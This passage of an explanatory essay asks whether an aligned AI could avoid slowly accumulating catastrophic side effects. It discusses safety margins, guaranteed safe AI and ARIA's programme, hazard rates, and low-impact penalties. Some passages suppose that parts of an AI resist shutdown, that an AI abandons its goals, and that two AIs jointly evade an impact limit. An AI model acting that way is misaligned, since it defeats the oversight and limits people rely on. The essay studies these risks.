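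The first answer is weak, because Ellen's own argument is about decades to centuries. It is better to count generations than years. Humans go through about 160 generations in 4,000 years, and code that an AI copies every day would go through as many in less than six months. The last answer is the most serious, but it assumes that the other machines wouldn't stop the exceptions while they were still rare.

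One reader of *Deconfusing AI and evolution* expected selection to be so weak, and the AI so good at removing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Ellen gave several reasons why selection among machines would be fast, but said that calculating the rate was "above my paygrade".

### How much correction is enough?

Suppose that a harmful variant spreads faster than the alternatives by a fraction s per generation, and that the AI finds and removes a fraction c of its copies. While the variant is rare, its share of the population is multiplied in each generation by

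(1 + s)(1 − c)

The variant dies out if this factor is less than 1, which is true whenever c is even slightly larger than s. If the variant spreads 1% faster and the AI catches only 5% of the copies per generation, the factor is about 0.96. Even if one part in a million turns into the variant every generation, the variant's share levels off at about 25 in a million.

An AI can therefore keep a variant rare without detecting most of its copies, as long as it removes copies faster than they spread. This isn't enough if a single copy can do fatal damage, for example by releasing a deadly microbe. Ellen's point about invisible variants also still applies, because a variant that the AI never detects has a c of zero and will keep spreading.

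Selection could kill everyone in this way only if the AI kept copying variants that have deadly effects and that it almost never detects. The effects would also have to stay hidden, or become irreversible before anyone noticed them. An AI that didn't know which software was drying the air could still measure the humidity and look for the cause.

Such variants may exist, but neither Ellen nor Landry has shown that they must arise, or that they would keep arising faster than an AI could learn to detect them. This is the fifth step of Petillo's summary, that staying aligned takes more control than any system can have. A comment under Petillo's post gives a formula for an AI's effect on the world, xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is the AI's capability, a is how fast its control grows with capability, and b is how fast the number of things it must control grows. If b is larger than a, any AI with x above 1 does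 more harm than good, and the harm grows with its capability.

Ellen expects b to exceed a because the number of possible interactions between an AI's parts grows at least exponentially as it adds parts. But most possible interactions never happen, and engineers can prevent many of the rest. For example, a million thermostats in a million houses hardly affect each other. Nobody has measured a or b for anything like a superintelligence, and b depends partly on how the AI chooses to build.

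## Can a safety margin replace a forecast?

An AI that can't foresee or correct every harm might still avoid catastrophe by staying far from anything dangerous. Engineers build bridges with this kind of safety margin, which is why Rutt thought AI could be safe enough without certainty. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry also wanted AI to have such a margin, but objected that engineers have reliable models of bridges and not of AI.

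Landry compared the difference to the one between infinite sums that settle on a value and those that don't. As terms are added, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 1, while 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … never goes above 1, so anyone who only needs it to stay below 2 doesn't have to predict its value. Similarly, a safety margin requires a reliable limit on what can happen, but no forecast of what will happen within that limit. Bridge engineers don't know which lorries will cross in 2060, so they assume that heavy lorries will fill the whole deck and build the bridge to carry more than that.

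Engineers also needed time to learn how to do this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### Staying inside a safe set

A safety margin is the gap between the worst effect a bound allows and the level at which harm begins. If a full lift weighs at most two tonnes and its cable breaks at ten, the margin is eight tonnes, and nobody has to predict who will take the lift.

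The margin is harder to find when a system changes over time, because a small problem today may grow into a large one. Control engineers therefore look for a safe set, a range of states that the system never leaves as long as disturbances stay within a known limit.

Suppose a water weed doubles its area on a lake every week. Boats bring in up to 4 more hectares of it a week, and at the end of each week a harvester can remove up to 10. If the weed covers x hectares now, then next week it covers at most

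2x + 4 − 10 = 2x − 6

If x is 6 or less, then 2x − 6 is also 6 or less, so the range from 0 to 6 hectares is a safe set. This arithmetic applies to every future week and doesn't require knowing when the boats will come.

Suppose that the fish suffocate once the weed covers 50 hectares. If the weed covers 7 hectares now, its worst-case area over the next six weeks is 8, 10, 14, 22, 38 and then 70 hectares. The fish could therefore suffocate even though the lake seems to have plenty of margin today. The margin that matters is the distance to the edge of the safe set, which can be much smaller than the distance to the harm.

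An AI could run the harvester even if nobody understood how it made decisions. Nora Ammann describes a suitable design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A capable but unpredictable controller runs the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. Before each action, a checker confirms that the simple controller could still return the system to safety after it. On the lake, the AI could harvest however it liked as long as the weed was sure to stay within 6 hectares. Otherwise, the simple controller would take over and run the harvester at full power.

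The proof depends on the figures of 4 and 10 hectares being correct. If a flood washed in 20 hectares of weed, or the harvester broke down, the lake could leave the safe set, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this in advance.

### How much heat could an AI release?

The same approach works for some effects on the whole planet. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever they are computing or making. Suppose an AI's machinery used 10¹⁵ watts. The Earth's surface has an area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the extra heating would be

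10¹⁵ / (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 watts per square metre

How much warming this causes depends on how strongly the climate responds. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, and very likely by between 2 and 5 °C. Since a doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.8 °C, or by 1.35 °C at the high end. If waste heat has the same effect per watt as carbon dioxide, the AI's machinery would eventually warm the planet by about 1.6 °C, and perhaps by 2.6 °C.

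That is fifty times as much power as people use today. Humanity's energy use is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which adds 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about 0.03 °C. (Greenhouse gases cause far more warming than this.)

We can also start from a limit on warming and calculate a cap on the AI's power use. To keep the warming from its waste heat below 0.1 °C, the AI would have to keep the extra heating below about 0.12 watts per square metre, or 6 × 10¹³ watts in total. A cautious AI would assume that climate sensitivity is at the high end of the range, which lowers the cap to about 3.8 × 10¹³ watts, nearly twice humanity's present use.

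No one has to predict what the AI will do with the power. Even if it rewrote all its code and replaced every factory, the bound would hold as long as its power use stayed under the cap. The cap would also be hard to exceed by accident. A large nuclear reactor gives off about 3 gigawatts of heat, so reaching the cautious limit would take more than 12,000 of them, and the world has fewer than 500. Even if selection favoured machine parts that used more power, the AI would almost certainly notice the extra power stations.

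But fast growth would soon make the cap matter. If the AI's energy use started at humanity's present level and grew by 30% a year, it would pass the cautious limit within three years and reach 10¹⁵ watts in about fifteen.

A small target such as 0.1 °C also keeps the planet close to the climate in which scientists have measured its response. The calculation would be much less reliable for 5 °C, because tipping points could change the response. Even 0.1 °C might matter if greenhouse gases had already brought the planet to the edge of a tipping point.

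The bound covers only the planet's average temperature. An AI could stay under the cap and still overheat a river by building all its power stations on one bank. It could also cause much more warming by burning coal, because the carbon dioxide eventually traps far more heat than the fire gives off. Each kind of side effect needs its own bound, and someone has to think of the side effect before they can set one.

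### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would start to fuse. If the energy from fusion heated more air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, a year after the first bombs exploded.

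The three physicists compared how fast hot air around a bomb could gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, rather than trying to predict what would happen in the air. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that nuclei with enough energy would react every time they met, and that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it.

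Even so, the report found that losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was smaller at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But this is hundreds of times hotter than an exploding hydrogen bomb, and heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if it all reacted perfectly. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

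Eight years later, weapon designers at the same laboratory seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States detonated it at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

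The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that about 40% was lithium-6, which the designers knew would react. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Doubling the highest prediction from Los Alamos would have given 14 megatons, less than the actual yield, so even a safety factor of two would have been too small.

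Bravo's designers were experts in a mature science who knew that a mistake could kill people, but they assumed the best about lithium-7 instead of assuming the worst, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done with nitrogen. If they had treated all the lithium as fuel, they would have had to prepare for a much larger explosion. An AI could follow the same rule and treat every ingredient as dangerous until it has evidence otherwise, but this would protect it only from the ingredients it has listed.

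### How sure is a bound?

A bound can fail because the argument for it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take account of this. (Sandberg is the researcher who later worked on Ellen's hashiness model.) Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

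A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe (X) if its argument is sound (A). Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times more than the risk in the report. Even if the report concludes that catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero, the one in a million risk remains.

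Ord and colleagues think that one in 1,000 is optimistic for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. Flaws can be in the theory, the model or the calculation:

- Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of the time didn't include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.
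- Castle Bravo's designers had a sound theory, but their model left out lithium-7.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Safety arguments for particle colliders have had flaws too. Before a collider in New York State opened in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that part of the safety case treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was, since nobody could have survived to observe the Earth's destruction.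 After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

The best remedy is to have several independent arguments for the same bound. In the example above, suppose a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so flaws add only one in a billion to the risk. Physicists took this approach in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. They also showed that if this were wrong and the black holes could quickly destroy the Earth, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

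An AI's arguments are independent only if they don't share a blind spot. Two proofs that a gas is harmless aren't much better than one if both rely on the same list of chemical reactions.

This somewhat helps Ellen's case for uncontainability, because it limits how small a risk anyone can credibly claim. People can still show that a risk is below, say, 1% if their argument is unlikely enough to contain a flaw. The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Experience suggests that a bridge will probably still stand if a calculation about it is wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with a superintelligence, so it would be rash to assume that the chance is only one in 1,000.

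### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to provide quantitative bounds of this kind. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the AI's actions meet the specification. If an AI at a chemical plant proposed to open a valve, the world model would give the range of chlorine levels that could result in the nearby town. The verifier would approve the action only if it had a proof that the level would stay below a limit, or that the chance of exceeding it was small enough.

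Earlier work on verified software, such as the seL4 kernel, mostly concerns what programs do inside a computer. Guaranteed safe AI is more relevant to side effects because it covers what happens outside the computer. It is also much more demanding, because its definition requires the world model to include all the AI's potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to exaggerate them where possible. If the specification is that people survive, Ellen considers this task impossible.

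Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that chaos makes the world too complex to model accurately. They have three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the resulting guarantee weaker but still honest.
- An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must be able to predict the world, so good models must be possible.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit.

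The best of the three replies is that models can include uncertainty. The appeal to dangerous plans addresses an AI that intends harm, but an AI that can't predict anything about a lake can still poison it by accident. Ellen could accept the reply that every approach relies on assumptions, and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence.

They illustrate it with a simple formula. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model, then the AI is really safe with a probability of at least

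(1 − ε)ⁿ

For example, if ε is one in a million per day, the guarantee for a single day is excellent. Over a century, or about 36,500 days, it falls to 96.4%. The true risk could be far lower than 3.6%, because most errors in a model don't kill anyone, but the proof can't establish that. (Risks that add up over centuries are the subject of the next section.)

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

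Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that the program would behave as designed, but not that the parachute would open or that no transistor would fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

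Living things are harder to predict. According to Dickson, one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus by simulation would mean following those cells for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists recently found unfamiliar strands of RNA in the human gut and don't know what they do. Hatfield-Dodds adds that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

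A reader of Dickson's post objected that the proposal for DNA machines was narrower than this, and included machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Blocking known pathogens is much easier because it only requires comparing each order with a list, but it doesn't help with a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Ammann replies to the critics that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model's prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if no one knows the actual temperature or has measured every detail of the starting conditions. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't. The waste-heat bound is an example. Ammann would add monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a cautious backup system if they find any.

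A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But Ord and colleagues' formula shows why even a guarantee needs a backup: the argument for it may be flawed. The doubt about useful bounds is more serious. One can always write down a true bound, but if the best one for a new chemical is "this might kill everyone", the verifier will reject every plan that releases any of it. So the approach can be perfectly safe and still prevent the AI from doing anything useful.

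### What the research had produced by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use those tools, and demonstrate the results on physical systems. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced that nine British teams would work on methods for quantitative guarantees in safety-critical uses.

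ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that there was little point in training special ones. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to the tools. It also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, although the existing projects could finish. It turned its attention to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use.

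*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's new plan, still includes physical systems and scientific models as later goals. But for fields such as ecology and climate science, Ammann writes that researchers may have to check models for consistency rather than correctness. A consistent model can still leave out something important. For example, Castle Bravo's designers could have had a consistent model that left out the lithium-7 reaction.

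The programme has made some progress. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how they operate. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theoretical projects as finished and others as still active, and the agency was still accepting cybersecurity proposals. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a finished toolkit or a physical system with the kind of guarantee the programme originally promised. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

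AI may soon make proofs easy to find, but this wouldn't remove the main obstacle. Ammann expects that as checking improves, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA's retreat from physical applications means the best-funded attempt hasn't yet produced evidence that guarantees for them are feasible. It doesn't show that such guarantees are impossible, since ARIA gave other reasons for the change.

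### Which side effects have known bounds?

Some physical side effects already have good bounds, which the AI can use without new science. Heat is the clearest case, because energy is conserved and the AI can add up the energy its power stations produce. The total mass of a substance is also bounded, because it can't exceed what the AI makes or digs up.

Limiting the mass of a poison can limit the harm it does, if scientists know what dose is dangerous. Suppose a factory beside a reservoir of 10 billion litres never holds more than 10 kilograms of arsenic. If all of it leaked and mixed evenly, it would add one microgram per litre, a tenth of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water. Nobody has to predict how the leak might happen. But the calculation doesn't cover the water right next to the leak, which could be much more poisonous, and it depends on the guideline being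 right. The guideline was five times higher until 1993, so a safety margin of less than five under the old guideline would have been too small by the current one.

New chemicals are different because even a trace of one could be deadly. The imagined trace gas from earlier would never exceed one part in 100 billion of the atmosphere. At that concentration, a person breathing about 15 kilograms of air a day would inhale about 0.15 micrograms of the gas daily. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, can kill an adult who inhales less than one microgram. If the gas were equally poisonous and built up in the body, everyone would have a lethal dose within a week.

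No ordinary gas is anywhere near that poisonous, but we know this from chemistry and testing, not from the limit on mass. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on what human cells are like. Someone would have to learn that about cells by observation.

Ecological interactions can make a safety limit inadequate even for a chemical that scientists have studied. In the 1960s, the insecticide DDT was about ten million times more concentrated in fish-eating birds than in the water around them, because each animal in the food chain accumulated it from its prey. A limit that looked safe for the water didn't protect the birds, whose eggshells became thin and broke.

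An AI could test a new substance on many species, release it slowly and look for signs of accumulation. These steps would reduce the risk, but they would produce an estimate of the harm rather than a bound like the one for heat. To bound the harm from a substance whose effects nobody understood, the AI would have to keep it sealed away from living things or not make it.

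## Could an aligned AI keep the risk low for centuries by holding back?

An AI could hold back by refusing to make substances it doesn't understand. This would lower the risk in any one year, but Ellen and Landry are concerned with centuries, and small yearly risks add up.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. If it stays at p, the chance of getting through T years is

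(1 − p)^T

To keep the total risk over 1,000 years down to 1%, the yearly risk p has to be about 1 in 100,000. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long is only 37%. The chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)^T, which approaches zero as T grows, so any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually.

The total risk can stay low indefinitely if the yearly hazard keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the hazard is p per year in the first century and halves every century after that. The total risk is then about 100p + 50p + 25p + …, which never exceeds 200p. If p is 1 in 100,000, the total never exceeds 0.2%. If the hazard instead stayed constant at 1 in 100,000 per year, the total would reach about 0.2% after two centuries and keep rising.

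In *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then both at Oxford, studied how something could last forever by keeping copies of itself. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards if any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. Suppose each safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, failures are independent, and the AI replaces broken safeguards at the start of each year. With two safeguards, the chance that both fail in a given year is one in a million, so the chance of disaster over a million years is 63%. If the AI instead adds a third safeguard in year 10, a fourth in year 100, and another each time its age grows tenfold, the total risk over all time is only about 9 in a million. A million-year-old AI would need just eight safeguards.

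The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect every copy at once to dominate in practice. Extra copies don't help against those risks, just as extra safeguards don't help against a blind spot they all share. Eubanks (2008) points out that species survive through numbers, while a civilisation or an individual has to survive by being smart, which becomes harder if it keeps modifying itself.

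The hazard from blind spots falls only if the AI discovers unknown dangers faster than it creates new ones. Landry, commenting on Petillo's post, doubts that it would. In ordinary engineering, learning reduces the number of unknown factors, but an AI that keeps learning is itself a source of new ones. This is a good argument for changing less. An AI that ran the same factories for 200 years would gradually find out what was wrong with them, whereas one that redesigned everything each decade would have to start learning about its designs again each time.

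### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy thinks that no amount of care would be enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a bug on the first try, and it would have to stay bug-free for a century or more while modifying itself. He thinks people could keep up for a while, but not indefinitely.

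In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) broke this argument into its premises and compared it with the argument of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

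One of Yampolskiy's premises, which he left unstated and Koçak and colleagues inferred, is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That is true, but survival only requires that no bug kills everyone before someone fixes it.

The comparison with perpetual motion is also misleading. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics from its first turn, but no known law forbids a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, or one that falls over time. Yampolskiy concludes in his 2022 paper that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. He considers this inadequate when extinction is possible, but nothing else is 100% safe either.

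Yampolskiy argues, in part, that attackers need to find only one weakness. With unforeseen side effects, no attacker is searching for weaknesses, although selection among an AI's parts might have a similar result.

### Infinite time and 500 years

One reader of Petillo's post assumed that the proofs behind it rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens, and asked whether extinction would come soon enough to matter. Petillo replied that the arguments don't assume infinite time or periods too long to be relevant.

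The objection does apply to Ellen's formal definition of convergence, which even a tiny constant hazard would satisfy. The claim that convergence matters in practice therefore depends on Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years.

For extinction to be 99% likely within 500 years, a constant hazard would have to be about 0.9% per year. That is roughly 900 times the rate that keeps the risk over a millennium down to 1%. *The Control Problem* contrasts Landry's 500 years with the 3.7 billion years between the first life and the mass extinction that humans have begun to cause. Besides the speed at which factories can reproduce hardware, Ellen gives three reasons why machines would be so much faster:

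- They can reuse functions that already exist, whereas the first living things had to start from scratch.
- Standardised hardware lets code spread without anyone having to move or rebuild much matter.
- The Earth is much further from what machines need than from what living things need, so machines would change it more.

These are reasons to expect selection among machines to be faster than early evolution. But reproducing hardware in days to months isn't fast by biological standards. Life was microbial for most of those 3.7 billion years, and many microbes can divide within hours.

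A larger gap between the Earth's conditions and those machines need also takes more work to close. For example, Ellen expects machines to favour low oxygen. The air contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, and removing half of it over 500 years by rusting iron would take about 2.8 trillion tonnes of iron a year, roughly 1,500 times the world's steel production. An aligned AI would notice work on that scale. A poison could kill people with far less material, but how soon would depend on the poison. Landry's estimate is best treated as a guess.

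### Would an aligned AI see the danger and stop?

If people can work out that a superintelligence would eventually kill them, so can the superintelligence. Another reader of Petillo's post compared an aligned AI in this position to a villager who loves his neighbours, but is bitten by a werewolf and learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill them all. The reader expected the villager to kill himself first, and an aligned AI to shut itself down for the same reason.

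A different reader suggested less drastic options. The AI could stop modifying itself, or merge the subsystems that might otherwise drift away from its goals. It could also help humanity for 20 years and then fly into the Sun. A short working life avoids most of the problem with long periods, since a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to only 0.2% over 20 years. (Any slow-acting pollution it left behind would remain a danger.)

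Landry replied that the werewolf story assumes what it is supposed to prove. A villager who routinely protects his neighbours has a goal that lasts, and Landry denies that an AI's care for people can last. An AI that found lasting alignment impossible might give it up and pursue another goal, such as building better AIs. Landry added that there might be several AIs, not all of which would shut down, and that parts of a single AI might try to preserve themselves.

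But an AI that starts out aligned has a reason to set limits before its goals change, just as someone with early dementia can sign over control of their finances while they still understand the decision. The AI's concern for people has to last only until the limits are in place, as long as they then hold without that concern.

Landry's reply is stronger if the AI recognises the danger late. Petillo points out that an AI still in a laboratory might only have to persuade its developers not to continue. If an AI already ran machinery all over the world, shutting down might favour whichever parts were hardest to switch off. Deciding early would be safest, but that is also when the AI would have the least evidence that anything was wrong.

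The AI might also examine Landry's argument and find it unconvincing. If it thought the argument had, say, a 5% chance of being right, it might not shut down, but it would still have good reason to be careful.

### Ways of holding back

One precaution is for the AI to prefer steps it can undo. Developers already do this with software agents. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how fully they can be reversed or compensated for, and by default a gate requires permission for actions in the three riskiest.

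Undoing a change doesn't necessarily undo its effects, though. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes tests on an AI agent that handled airline tasks for simulated customers. When the researchers restored the agent's earlier version, it behaved as it originally had, but they couldn't take back answers the changed version had already given. Similarly, an AI could quickly restore a factory's software from a year ago, but it couldn't recover gas the factory had already released.

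Slow growth would leave an AI with far less to clean up when a harm takes a long time to appear. If a harm becomes visible after 30 years, an AI that grows by 30% a year will be about 2,600 times larger by then, while one that grows by 2% a year won't have doubled in size.

The AI could also try new technology on one island before using it everywhere. This would reveal local harms, but not harms that depend on how much the technology is used worldwide. A single factory making chlorofluorocarbons would never have caused a noticeable ozone hole. One of Petillo's readers asked Landry about an imaginary cancer vaccine that had shown no side effects in 150 years of trials. Landry thought such trials were probably good enough for something whose effects grow in proportion to its use, but not for something that grows exponentially, as a superintelligence might.

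Distance protects more reliably against effects nobody has thought of. A chip factory on the Moon can't poison soil bacteria on Earth with its exhaust. Petillo warns that keeping machines and living things apart would take constant vigilance, and a single lapse could matter if the machines copied themselves.

Finally, the AI could leave some of its own maintenance to people, even if it could do the work itself. Ellen's claim about convergence wouldn't cover an AI that depended on people. People would still face the risk of a single disastrous side effect, but the machinery couldn't keep running for long without them.

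### Can an AI aim to have little impact?

Researchers have also tried to build restraint into an AI's goals. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI should maximise

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's success at a task, R is its impact on the world, and μ is the weight given to that impact. To find R, the AI compares the world in which it is switched on with one in which it was never switched on.

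In a chaotic world, the future with the AI and the future without it will soon differ in almost every detail, whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob and decides the result. They don't want this to count as a high impact, because the AI had no way to predict it.

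They therefore compare probabilities. The AI considers millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a combination of values for all of them, then

R = the largest value of |P(V if on) − P(V if off)|

The breakfast adds nothing to R if, as far as the AI can tell, Alice is just as likely to win either way. A plan to take over the world would predictably disturb many of the quantities, so it would have a large R.

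This deals with chaos, but it means that an effect the AI can't foresee doesn't count, even if it is lethal. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage because it helps separate small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones. For physical side effects, the method helps when the AI can predict a change without knowing whether it is harmful. If the amount of a trace gas in the air is one of the quantities, venting 1,000 tonnes a year counts against the AI even if nobody suspects that the gas harms bacteria, but not if the gas is an impurity that nobody knows about.

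They acknowledge several other problems. As developers gradually lowered μ, the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between. An AI that modifies itself might change how it calculates R. Many AIs that each have a low impact could have a large impact together. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed later proposals and found that a formal definition of low impact was still elusive.

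### A test in a chaotic game

One later measure, attainable utility preservation, looks at how an action changes the AI's ability to achieve other goals. A robot that breaks a conveyor belt becomes worse at making almost anything, while a robot that moves a crate can usually move it back. For n extra goals, the penalty for an action is

(λ/n) × the sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the AI could expect to do at goal i afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

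*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this in SafeLife, a game based on a two-dimensional cellular automaton whose patterns can be chaotic. The AI earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The researchers also measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns, though this didn't affect its points. They gave it only one extra goal, generated without any information about which side effects to avoid. The table compares it with an AI that learned the same way but without the penalty.

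| Task | Damage to green patterns | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, fewer green cells | 28% as much | More |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% as much | Fewer |
| Build grey patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% as much | 111% as many |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as much | About the same |

They also tried penalising every difference from the starting position. On the task with randomly appearing cells, this AI usually earned no points, presumably because the grid kept changing no matter what the AI did. Comparing actions with doing nothing avoids much of this problem.

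When Turner and colleagues made the penalty too strong, the AI stopped moving. They warn that an AI can still make serious mistakes while it is learning, and that the measure may miss effects far from the AI. It may also miss harm to things the AI doesn't need. For example, killing soil bacteria would hardly reduce a machine's ability to make computer chips, so the penalty would be small unless one of the extra goals depended on soil.

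*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this work. Its method adjusts the penalty while the AI operates, instead of fixing λ in advance, and this gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur. This guarantee is useful for mistakes people can survive, but limiting how often violations occur isn't enough if a single one could kill everyone.

### What restraint costs

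If an asteroid were heading for Earth, an AI with a strict limit on its impact would let it hit, because deflecting it would change the world enormously. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest getting around this by having one AI calculate the horizontal aim of a laser and another the vertical aim. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and considers its own answer harmless. This works only if neither finds out that the other is running.

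The asteroid example shows that doing nothing isn't always safe, even though an aligned AI could make an exception for asteroids. Inaction also has effects that nobody foresees. If the AI held back a new refrigerant, people would keep using the old one, which might turn out to be worse.

Rivals may also outgrow a restrained AI. If two AIs start at the same size and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 30%, the faster one will be about 1,400 times larger after 30 years. Petillo worries that an AI weak enough to be safe couldn't stop people from building more dangerous ones, and that an AI powerful enough to stop them would have large side effects. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments for a while, "but not indefinitely" without new ways to coordinate. Restraint is therefore much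 easier for an AI that has no rivals, or whose rivals have agreed to the same limits.

### Precaution or a comparison of risks?

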